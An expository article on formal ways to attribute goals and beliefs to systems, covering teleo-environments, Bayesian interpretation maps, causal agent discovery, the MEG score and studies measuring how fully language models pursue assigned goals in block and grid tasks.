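Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative and the probability subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Rajcic and Søgaard similarly conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that the related view of Abel and colleagues makes agency a property of a perspective, not of the system itself. It proposes that genuine agency arises only in systems capable of the highest of three classes of information processing.

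The objection is right that what the method finds about the triangle depends on the alternatives considered. But two observers who agree on the candidates, their priors and the link from goal to action must get the same probability from the same run, so the result is not a matter of taste. This fits Dennett's view that adopting the intentional stance is optional but its success is objective.

A more basic difficulty is that the calculation treats agents and devices as separate classes from the start. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether agents and non-agents can be distinguished this way, even in principle. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of goal and environment, so by that standard the device that always pushes right is also a perfect agent.

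## Behaving as if pursuing a goal, and holding beliefs about it

The theorem about deterministic policies comes from research on as-if agency, which means behaving as though pursuing a goal, whatever goes on inside. People have long disagreed about whether a thermostat is an agent. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count even simple feedback systems as agents in their textbook on artificial intelligence, while the philosopher Fred Dretske held that such systems merely behave like agents in some ways. Researchers on as-if agency leave that dispute open and choose a formal theory of ideal rationality, then ask which goals and beliefs would make a system's behaviour rational under that theory. McGregor and colleagues apply this approach to behaviour alone, and some of the same researchers have applied it to a system's internal states.

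### Transducers and teleo-environments

McGregor and colleagues describe a system's behaviour as a transducer. At each step, a transducer gives the probability of each possible output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it turns into a transducer that describes how the system will behave from then on. A token in the corridor that pushes right and left alternately is one transducer before its first push and a different one afterwards, because its next push will be to the left. A token that always pushes right stays the same transducer.

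This definition is circular because it describes transducers in terms of other transducers and never reaches a simplest case. A mathematical method called coinduction makes such definitions rigorous. McGregor and colleagues also prove that a transducer is equivalent to a rule that gives the probability of every sequence of outputs for each sequence of inputs, where no output depends on later inputs. Two machines that respond identically are the same transducer, even if their mechanisms differ.

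A teleo-environment is a transducer with a goal attached. It takes the system's actions as inputs and outputs the system's sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system never receives. At each step, this signal is either "success" or "nothing". A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of producing at least one success.

Suppose success means reaching food in cell 5, and the food has a one in ten chance of disappearing at each step. Starting from cell 2, a token that pushes right three times succeeds with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73. A token that first pushes left needs five pushes and succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Always pushing right is therefore optimal.

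A teleo-environment represents what an observer takes the system to believe about its surroundings and what the observer takes it to want, so it need not resemble the real surroundings. If the system's policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, the observer can consistently attribute those beliefs and that goal to the system. Teleo-environments can therefore describe a token that goes to cell 5 because it wrongly believes that its food is there, which Flint's target sets could not. However, they also leave more explanations open than inverse reinforcement learning usually does, because the observer can vary the environment as well as the goal.

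### Reading beliefs from optimal behaviour

A system's beliefs should change as it receives information. McGregor and colleagues derive a rule for this change from optimality alone, without assuming that anything inside the system represents a belief.

Let π be a policy that is optimal for a teleo-environment ε. The system takes an action a and receives a reading s, and the rest of its behaviour is a new policy, π′. Let ε′ be the environment that remains, given a, s and no success at this step. McGregor and colleagues prove that π′ is optimal for ε′. The probability of at least one success is

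P(success now) + Σ P(a, s, no success now) × P(success later, given a, s and no success now)

where the sum runs over all actions and readings. If another policy did better than π′ in ε′, a system could start with π and switch to that policy after a and s. The switch would raise one term of the sum and leave the others unchanged, so π would not have been optimal in the first place.

The observer can therefore treat ε′ as the system's updated beliefs and goal. Going from ε to ε′ is a form of Bayesian updating. Surprisingly, the update is conditioned on success not having occurred, even though the system has no access to the signal and may have succeeded.

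McGregor and colleagues explain why with an example. At the first step, a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it enters environment Y. In X, action A brings another success, while in Y only action B brings success. The system's sensors can't distinguish X from Y, so ordinary Bayesian updating gives X a probability of 0.9. But a system in X has already succeeded, so A gains it nothing, while choosing B raises the probability of succeeding at least once from 0.9 to 1. An optimal system therefore acts as though it were certain to be in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating value-laden filtering.

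To avoid value-laden filtering, the observer can restate the goal by rewriting the teleo-environment so that no success can follow the first one. Each policy's probability of success stays the same, and ordinary Bayesian updating then works. In the example, the system now gives X a probability of 90 per cent but has nothing to gain there, so it still chooses B. The observer therefore can't tell from this behaviour whether the system is sure that it is in Y, or thinks that it is probably in X and that nothing it does there matters.

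### When a policy is the only optimal one

A policy is deterministic if and only if some teleo-environment makes it the only optimal policy. This theorem casts doubt on separating agents from devices.

One half of the proof concerns policies that involve chance. Any such policy is a mixture of other policies, and its probability of success is a weighted average of theirs. One of those policies must do at least as well as the mixture, so the mixture is never the only optimal policy.

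The other half constructs a testing environment for any deterministic policy. The sensor readings are random, and at every step the system has a 3/4 chance of success as long as it has done exactly what the policy prescribes. Once it departs from the policy, it can no longer succeed. The policy eventually succeeds with probability 1, and every other policy has some probability of failing. For example, if the policy is to always push right, a token that pushes left on its third push has had only three chances to succeed, so it fails with probability (1/4)³, or 1/64.

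An environment can single out one policy only if the system can never be certain it has succeeded and every sensor reading is always possible. The testing environment meets both conditions. If either failed, there would be circumstances in which the system could do anything without reducing its probability of success. The corridor with food in cell 5 fails the first condition, since a token that has reached the food can then push either way.

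The theorem implies that, without further restrictions, optimal behaviour has no special mark that an observer could look for. Any deterministic behaviour qualifies.

The theorem does not imply that such attributions are useful. In a testing environment, an observer attributes to the token the belief that a single left push would make success impossible. Like the made-to-measure utility function, this belief is chosen to fit the behaviour. McGregor and colleagues doubt that explaining a real agent this way would often, if ever, help. They acknowledge that their framework shows which attributions are consistent but not which are better or more natural. The framework also can't distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same circumstances. A person can believe that a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, and the difference may affect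 how quickly they answer a question or which mistakes they make.

### The absent-minded driver

The theorem assumes that every policy is available to the system. Real systems have limited memory, and the best policy for a system with limited memory can involve chance. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, known as the absent-minded driver. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to leave at the second one, but has no memory and can't tell how many exits have already gone by. The driver must therefore behave the same way at every exit. If p is the probability of leaving at any given exit, the probability of passing the first and taking the second is

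(1 − p) × p

This is zero for a driver who always leaves or never leaves, and highest, at 1/4, when p is 1/2. Among drivers without memory, the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at every exit. The only optimal policy in a restricted class can therefore be random.

The rule for updating beliefs fails as well. Once the driver has passed the first exit, success requires leaving at the next one. A driver who leaves 99% of the time would then succeed with probability 0.99, but the driver who tosses a fair coin succeeds only half the time. The proof by splicing fails because the driver would need memory to switch to a better policy after the first exit. An observer can still attribute to the driver the goal of leaving at the second exit, but not beliefs that update correctly. McGregor and colleagues construct a similar counterexample for systems with a larger but fixed number of memory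 states.

They suspect that limits like these could help identify the better attributions. But the observer would have to know the limits first. An observer who wrongly assumed that the driver had a perfect memory and behaved optimally would conclude from the coin-tossing that the driver didn't care which exit to take.

### Beliefs as physical states

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player showed that two systems can behave identically but work differently. An observer who can see a system's internal states can ask whether those states could serve as its beliefs. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) make this question precise in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* for a machine that changes its internal state, perhaps partly at random, whenever it receives an input.

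An interpretation map assigns a belief to each physical state of the machine. A belief is a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world, such as the temperature of a room. The interpretation also includes a model, which gives the probability of each change in the hidden feature and each input it produces. The observer chooses both the map and the model, but they must be consistent with each other and with the machine.

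Write b(h | y) for the probability that state y assigns to the hidden value h. Suppose that the machine is in state y, receives input s and moves to state y′. The observer uses b(h | y) and the model to calculate P(h, s | y), the probability that the next hidden value will be h and the next input s. Adding these probabilities over all values of h gives P(s | y). By Bayes' rule, the probability of h after the input should be P(h, s | y) / P(s | y). But the map already assigns a belief to y′, so the two must agree:

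b(h | y′) = P(h, s | y) / P(s | y)

This is the consistency condition. It must hold for every state, every input and every next state that the machine could reach, unless the input has probability zero under the beliefs in state y. Bayes' rule is undefined for such an input, so the machine may move to any state.

### A thermostat with two states

Consider a thermostat with two internal states, C and W. Once a minute it receives a reading of "cold" or "warm". A cold reading puts it in state C and a warm reading puts it in state W, whichever state it was in before. An observer might try to interpret its states using any of three models.

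| Model of the room and the sensor | What state C would mean | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is always right, and the room may change between readings | the room is certainly cold | yes |
| The sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, and the room never changes | no single probability works | no |
| The sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, and the room is cold or warm at random each minute | the room is cold with probability 80 per cent | yes |

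With a perfect sensor, the latest reading is enough to tell whether the room is cold. After a cold reading, the room must be cold, whatever the thermostat believed before, and the thermostat is always in state C.

The second model fails because the thermostat can't store accumulated evidence. Suppose state C means that the room is cold with probability 80 per cent. A second cold reading should multiply the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and raise the probability to 94 per cent. But the thermostat stays in state C, which still means 80 per cent. A further cold reading would leave the probability unchanged only if it were already 0 or 1. But if state C means that the room is certainly cold, a warm reading can't change that belief either, so state W must also mean that the room is certainly cold. Both states then carry the same belief, which makes the interpretation trivial.

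The third model uses the same unreliable sensor but avoids this problem, because old readings provide no information about a room that changes at random. The probability that the room is cold returns to 50 per cent before each reading, and a cold reading always raises it to 80 per cent.

A machine with more states could handle evidence about something that never changes. Virgo and colleagues describe a counter that receives heads or tails as inputs and stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails. An observer can interpret it as inferring which of two coins is producing the inputs, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 25 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first coin by 3, so if the odds start even, a lead of two heads corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent. A machine that counts heads and tails separately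 can be interpreted the same way, but an observer can also interpret it as estimating the bias of a single coin, which could take any value. The machine's dynamics do not favour either interpretation.

When there are finitely many states and inputs, the condition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every input can take the machine from any state to any other, then every state must carry the same belief. The thermostat would therefore lose all its non-trivial interpretations if it had even a one in a billion chance of ending up in the wrong state after each reading. This is a serious limitation because every real thermostat is slightly unreliable. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate Bayesian reasoning, but they don't provide any.

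### Adding actions and a goal

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the method from reasoners, which have beliefs but no goal, to agents. Its models are partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), which also specify how the hidden state responds to the machine's actions and include a reward function that represents the machine's goal. Biehl and Virgo also require the machine, in each of its states, to output the best action for the belief that the map assigns to that state. They call the machine together with such a POMDP an agent. The machine never observes the rewards, which exist only in the interpretation.

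Suppose the thermostat runs a boiler in state C and turns it off in state W. The observer uses the model with a perfect sensor and adds these assumptions. Running the boiler for a minute makes the room warm in the next minute with probability 0.9. With the boiler off, a warm room stays warm with probability 0.8 and a cold room stays cold. Each warm minute adds 1 to the reward, each minute of burning fuel subtracts 0.5, and the discount factor is 0.9.

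If the boiler runs only when the room is cold, a warm room is worth about 1.38 more than a cold one, counting future rewards. In a cold room, running the boiler raises the chance of a warm next minute by 0.9, which is worth about 1.1 after discounting. In a warm room, it raises the chance by only 0.1, which is worth about 0.12. The fuel costs 0.5, so the boiler is worth running only when the room is cold. The thermostat runs it only then, so the observer can attribute to the thermostat the goal of keeping the room warm without wasting fuel.

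If fuel were free, running the boiler would be worthwhile even when the room is warm. The thermostat turns the boiler off then, so the observer can't attribute to it both the same beliefs and the goal of having as many warm minutes as possible.

However, the reverse of the successful interpretation is also consistent. The thermostat could want the room cold while believing that its readings are reversed and that the boiler cools the room. The calculation is the same with "cold" and "warm" swapped. Biehl and Virgo allow such interpretations because they require a system's beliefs to be consistent, not correct. In principle, even a machine with no outputs could have an interpretation in which it influences the world. Virgo and colleagues leave open the possibility that evidence from outside the machine, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it to do, could decide between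 interpretations.

Biehl and Virgo also apply their definition to a harder problem, which Edward Sondik solved in 1978. They built a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. Under the map, this number represents the probability of one of two hidden states. The machine switches from one action to the other when the number reaches 0.1188, the threshold in the optimal solution.

Dennett asked whether the intentional stance improves prediction, while Biehl and Virgo ask whether beliefs and goals are consistent with what the physical states do. Their approach assumes that the observer already knows how the system works, which they admit is a strong assumption. Such an observer can predict the thermostat perfectly without attributing a goal to it, so a consistent interpretation adds no new predictions.

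### Representation theorems

Decision theorists have an older way of deriving beliefs and goals. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's preference ordering meets certain formal conditions, it matches a ranking by expected value. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, the agent ranks lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. In Leonard Savage's version, the agent ranks acts whose results depend on unknown facts about the world, and the theorem yields the agent's probabilities as well as its utilities.

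McGregor and colleagues see a loose similarity to their own theorem that every deterministic policy is the only optimal solution to some problem. But they don't assume that the observer knows the agent's preferences, because an observer must already know an agent's beliefs to infer its preferences from its choices, and vice versa.

The classic theorems also establish more, because they determine the representation up to fairly simple transformations, such as doubling every utility. By contrast, two teleo-environments that single out the same policy can have almost nothing in common.

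A preference ordering contains much more information than a policy, because it also ranks the options that the agent rejects. For example, always pushing right is optimal in the testing environment and in the one with food in cell 5, but the other policies rank differently in the two environments. When the food is in cell 5, a token that makes one mistake has a 59 per cent chance of reaching it, whether the mistake is on the first push or the third. In the testing environment, the chance of success is 75 per cent after a mistake on the first push and 98 per cent after one on the third. An observer who knew how the token ranked these two mistakes could tell the environments apart, but a token that never makes a mistake doesn't reveal that ranking.

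### The free energy principle

The free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, also treats a system's internal states as representing probabilities about the outside world. An early version describes how internal, external, sensory and active states continuously influence one another, and assumes that these states together have a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that stays the same over time. That distribution supplies the model, so the system's beliefs are about the environment it actually inhabits.

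McGregor and colleagues observe that work on the free energy principle tends to look for a single privileged set of beliefs, whereas they consider every set that fits. Deriving the model from the real environment would presumably exclude the thermostat's mirror image, because real boilers warm rooms. But Biehl and Virgo point out that a model derived this way can't differ from the real environment. An interpretation map can also describe a system that reasons consistently from a false model, for example after being moved to surroundings where its old inferences no longer hold.

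The free energy principle has the advantage of covering approximate inference, which the consistency condition does not. Virgo and colleagues found structures in it that resemble their own machines, models and interpretation maps, but could not establish whether the principle amounts to the same kind of consistency condition.

### Whether the attributions describe anything real

If observers can attribute a goal to anything, and several goals to the same thermostat, these attributions might seem to reveal more about the observer than about the system. Dennett's standard in *Real Patterns*, that a description should be shorter than a full listing, suggests a way to tell which attributions are informative about the system. A testing environment contains a complete copy of the policy, so describing the system's behaviour in terms of that environment makes the description no shorter. Attributing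 to AlphaGo's network the goal of winning at Go makes it much shorter. This standard therefore provides a way to rank attributions, which McGregor and colleagues lack.

Brevity doesn't always single out one interpretation, though. The mirror-image interpretation of the thermostat, in which it wants a cold room, is about as short as the ordinary one, in which it wants a warm room. Dennett accepted that such ties could occur. He thought two observers might attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person, and even make different predictions, without any deeper fact to show which beliefs the person really had. This is easier to accept when two descriptions differ in small ways than when they attribute opposite goals.

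Simon McGregor and Ron Chrisley (2020), in *The physical mandate for belief-goal psychology*, argue that physics gives a reason to describe some systems in terms of goals and beliefs. An observer can sometimes predict an event from an assumption about what will happen later. For example, someone who knows that a system will end up at its food can predict which way it will push. But physical influences are local, so the system can't respond to a change that hasn't yet affected it. If someone secretly moves the food, the system will keep heading for the old location. The observer's explanation must therefore include something that stands in for the food's location and can be wrong, which is much like a belief.

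The argument explains why an observer who uses either goals or beliefs will usually need both. It also counts against the thermostat's mirror image, because it starts from an outcome that the system tends to bring about, which here is a warm room. But a system with badly mistaken beliefs may never bring about what it wants, so an observer who starts from the outcome can infer the wrong goal, as with Flint's target sets.

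## Testing for a goal by changing the circumstances

An observer who can change a system's circumstances learns more than one who only watches. In a corridor of five cells, a token whose goal is cell 5 behaves identically to a device that pushes right. Adding a sixth cell distinguishes them, because only the token with the goal would stay at cell 5. Causal models help an observer choose such changes and interpret the response.

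A causal model is a set of variables with an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first directly affects the second. Each variable has a mechanism, a rule that gives the probability of each of its values given the values of the variables that point to it. An intervention sets a variable or replaces its mechanism from outside, leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. Its results can differ from what observation suggests. For example, a falling barometer needle often precedes a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one.

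### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

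In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The table shows how the mouse's chances change when an experimenter alters the ice or the cheese.

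| What the experimenter changes | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 30% |
| The ice now sends it the wrong way three times in four | 30% | 70% |
| The cheese is now on the left nine times in ten | 30% | 70% |
| Both | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left if the experimenter makes either change alone, and go back to the right if the experimenter makes both. But it can do this only if it has a chance to learn about the changes. Kenton and colleagues imagine the mouse playing many rounds and learning only from earlier ones, so the experimenter alters the ice for every round and waits for the mouse's habits to settle. Altering it for a single round would reveal nothing, because the mouse could not adapt in time.

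So far the mouse might care about the cheese or about which square it ends up in. To find out, the experimenter tosses a coin in every round to decide whether the mouse gets cheese, regardless of where it ends up. The mouse's habits then no longer change when the ice does, which shows that its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The cheese affects nothing else in the model, so it counts as a utility variable, something the mouse wants for its own sake.

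Another test checks that the mouse's choice is a decision. A variable counts as a decision only if it stops adapting once it has no effects. The experimenter therefore puts the mouse in a random square, regardless of its choice, and then moves the cheese. If the mouse still changes its choice, it can't be doing so to get the cheese, so the choice does not count as a decision.

Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm. For each pair of variables, it changes one, holds all variables outside the pair fixed, and checks whether the other responds. They prove that the algorithm labels every decision and utility correctly under five assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, and another is that the experimenter can impose any deterministic rule on any variable, in a way that agents can respond to. Few experiments on real animals or people would meet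 these conditions.

### Reversing the controls

In the corridor, the experimenter can reverse the controls, so that a right push moves the token left and vice versa. The token starts in cell 2 as before, and the system has had time to learn how the controls work.

| System | Food in cell 5 | Food moved to cell 1 | Food in cell 5, controls reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device that pushes right | pushes right | pushes right | pushes right and ends in cell 1 |
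| Device that pushes towards the food | pushes right | pushes left | pushes right and ends in cell 1 |
| Agent that wants the food | pushes right | pushes left | pushes left and ends in cell 5 |

Reversing the controls distinguishes the agent from a device with the rule "push towards the food", which moving the food could not do. A more complex device could monitor its own movements and switch to whichever push brings the food closer, and that device would be an agent by the causal criterion.

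Reversing the controls does not show whether the token is competent. A token that wants cell 1 but always picks the worst push would also switch to pushing left and still end up in cell 5. Such a token is excluded only by the assumption of optimal choice. The experiment therefore identifies which variable the token's choices depend on, but it does not resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's doubt about telling wants from mistakes.

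Kenton and colleagues see two advantages in the causal test over comparing agents and devices by description length. A system that makes a single two-way choice produces too little behaviour to compress, yet it may still adapt. The length comparison is also based only on what a system actually does, so it may count the rock in the pipe as an agent. Both points are fair, but the causal test demands much more of the observer, who must be able to change how the world works and inform the system of the change.

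### Thermostats and their makers

An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If someone replaced the boiler with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat a program trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the policy no longer adapts once training ends, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They think this helps explain where simple systems get their goals. It also means that the goal an experimenter discovers may be the designer's.

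*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* reaches a similar conclusion about simple thermostats by sorting systems into three classes according to how they process information. Systems in the lowest class, such as simple thermostats, react without memory. Those in the middle class have memory but follow fixed rules, and those in the highest class have rules that change with their own past activity. The paper presents membership in the highest class as necessary for agency but not sufficient. A brake pad's response also changes with its past activity, because the pad wears down with use, but nobody would conclude that it has a goal.

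The causal test's results depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, the algorithm labels the mouse's position as what the mouse wants. Kenton and colleagues accept this dependence and advise including only variables that the experimenter knows how to measure and change.

### Scoring the fit to a candidate goal

Kenton's criterion gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead defines a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), for how much better a candidate goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

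To avoid assuming that the system is competent, the observer considers every level of success it could reach and, for each level, takes the most random policy that reaches it. In a Markov decision process, these policies follow the noise model of Cao and colleagues, with β in place of 1/λ. A negative β describes a system that tends to pick bad actions. The observer chooses the β that predicts best:

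MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here π_β(a | s) is the probability the model assigns to the action the system takes, and n is the number of available actions. The sum is over the system's decisions, and the average is over the runs its actual policy produces.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right, and goes towards it eight times in ten. The best model gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5, or −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single two-way choice.

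The token's six pushes to the right can score at most 6 ln 2, or 4.16. Under each goal in the table, the run gives the highest or lowest possible total, so its score depends only on how many of the 64 possible sequences of pushes give the same total.

| Candidate utility function | Sequences with the same total | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each push that ends in cell 5 | 1 | ln(64/1) = 4.16 |
| −1 for each push that ends in cell 5 | 1 | ln(64/1) = 4.16 |
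| −1 for each push that ends in cell 1 | 20 | ln(64/20) = 1.16 |
| The same number for every run | 64 | ln(64/64) = 0 |

The first two rows have the same score because multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves MEG unchanged. A system that is uniquely bad at achieving a goal therefore scores as high as one that is uniquely good at it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that anyone who dislikes this could give a negative score to systems that do worse than chance. A system that acts at random scores zero for every goal, and any system scores zero for a goal it can't affect.

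An observer who doesn't know the utility function can try a class of them and take the highest score. For the mouse, the class might include every utility function that depends only on whether it gets the cheese. Because of the invariances, there are only three: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring. The class must not include utility functions that depend on the system's own actions, because every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some function of that kind.

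MEG can't separate ends from means as Kenton's test does. "Measuring Goal-Directedness" proves that if a token can affect whether it gets food only through its position, its MEG score for position is at least as high as its score for food. An observer therefore doesn't always have to wait for a distant outcome, because a system that aims at next week's state of the world must also appear to aim at tomorrow's.

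The experiments used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top edge. The system started in the top left corner and had to reach the top right, while wind sometimes blew it a square closer to the cliff. As the researchers raised its rate of random moves from 10 to 90 per cent, its score fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target from one square to four. The score for the true goal fell, because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the system is aiming for the goal. But when the researchers searched over a class of utility functions, the score stayed high, because the system always went to the nearest target squares. A utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the true goal did.

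MEG therefore measures how well a candidate goal fits the behaviour, not whether the system has that goal. For example, a device that pushes right in every cell gets the full score of 4.16 with cell 5 as the candidate goal. A low score does not show that the system has no goal, since the observer may have overlooked the variable that the goal concerns. The score also depends on circumstances, because two policies that differ only in the starting state can lead to different parts of a grid and so get very different scores.

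### Whether goal-directedness is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that problems like these rule out any objective measure. If the maze has no cheese, or has a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one determined to find cheese. MEG would normally be zero in both cases, but they object that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every mouse is as goal-directed as it could be. They are right about the maximum, but zero still seems the sensible score, because behaviour in such a maze provides no evidence about what the mouse wants. An observer would need to watch the mouse in a different maze to find that out.

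The problem is harder when two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one heads away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG treats everything outside the system as a fixed background, but the second mouse responds to the first. Game theory can represent the situation, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

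They don't expect much from looking inside the system either, because the same goal can take many physical forms, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse that searches for cheese may represent it only as something yellow. In an experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other programs, called probes, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance.

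This experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. A network's weights fully determine what it does, so if networks trained on the two tasks behave differently, that difference must be in their weights, even if the probes couldn't find it. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the design of the probes might explain the failure, though they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly.

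They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many agents, but are also open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and apply them in suitable settings.

A measure relative to stated candidates is still informative, as it was in the comparison between agents and devices. An observer who considers only two goals for the token, reaching cell 5 and avoiding cell 1, has good reason to prefer the first, but can't claim that no other goal would fit as well.

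### Predicting behaviour after a change

A goal that fits a system's behaviour in one setting may not predict its behaviour in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how much an observer can predict in a favourable case. They assume that the system always takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its own causal model of the world. They also assume that this model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original setting, and that the observer can see how much utility each decision brings there. But the observer doesn't know what the model implies about settings the system hasn't encountered.

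In their example, a medical program chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. Whichever treatment they get, 40 per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. Of these, half do well on A and all do well on B. Among the other 60 per cent, a third do well on either treatment. Now suppose every patient also takes a second drug that guarantees healthy blood pressure.

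The original data don't show how the other 60 per cent of patients would do with healthy blood pressure, so A could be the better treatment even though B looks like the obvious choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both fit the data perfectly. In one, 20 per cent of all patients taking the second drug would do well on A and 80 per cent on B. In the other, 80 per cent would do well on A and 40 per cent on B. The program might be using either model, so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

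The data do narrow the possibilities. On A, 20 per cent of all patients had healthy blood pressure and did well, so A's success rate after the change must be at least 20 per cent. It can't be above 80 per cent, because another 20 per cent had healthy blood pressure and did badly. B's rate must be between 40 and 100 per cent. The observer can rule out a decision only if its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. For ruling out A, the condition is

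P(well and healthy | B) > P(well and healthy | A) + 1 − P(healthy | A)

Here "healthy" means having healthy blood pressure before the change. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.8, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90 per cent of patients had started with healthy blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, A's range would be 45 to 55 per cent and B's 90 to 100, so the program would certainly choose B. Bellot and colleagues prove that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient. Behaviour is therefore easier to predict when the changed circumstances were already common in the original setting.

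This can mislead an observer who tests for goals by changing the circumstances. If the program unexpectedly chose A, the observer might conclude that it didn't want its patients to do well, when it only had a different belief about blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues also show that an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

### Measurements on language models

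Language models are programs trained to predict text, and people can set them tasks by describing a goal in words. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, ask how fully such models use their abilities in pursuit of a given goal. A model that fails because it lacks an ability should not lose marks, so they define goal-directedness as

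(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A model that builds a 17 cm tower scores 2/3 if random stacking gives 15 cm and full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm.

The tasks involved three, four or five blocks in a simulated world. In one task, a model had to measure the blocks' heights with a tool whose typical error was a tenth of the height, then build the tallest possible tower from two of them. In others, it had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible, sometimes while random events disrupted its actions. Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block, and simulated how well a model with those abilities could do on the whole task. In March and April 2025, they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with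 each number of blocks.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, and then continued without taking more. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Telling one model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but they remained well below what its abilities allowed.

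The method assumes that models use more of their ability on small tests than on large tasks. A model that underperformed equally on both would get a full score. The method also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. As Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short, so a low score could reflect a competing goal rather than a lack of goals.

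Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the circumstances more systematically and also looked inside the model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on 300 grids, ten times on each. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes, and the model could see the whole grid. It chose worse moves as the grids became larger and more cluttered. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, as expected if the model was aiming for the goal rather than repeating particular moves.

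Other changes showed that a key could divert the model from the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games. An observer who saw only the runs with a door could not have distinguished a tendency to seek keys from a tendency to seek the goal.

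The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. The better probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, but placed the model and the goal only approximately. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the reconstructed map, which Arghal and colleagues take as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since there are only four possible moves and two of them are often equally good. The real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed map did. The researchers think this is because they reduced each approximate location to a single square, and allowing several likely squares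 improved the match.

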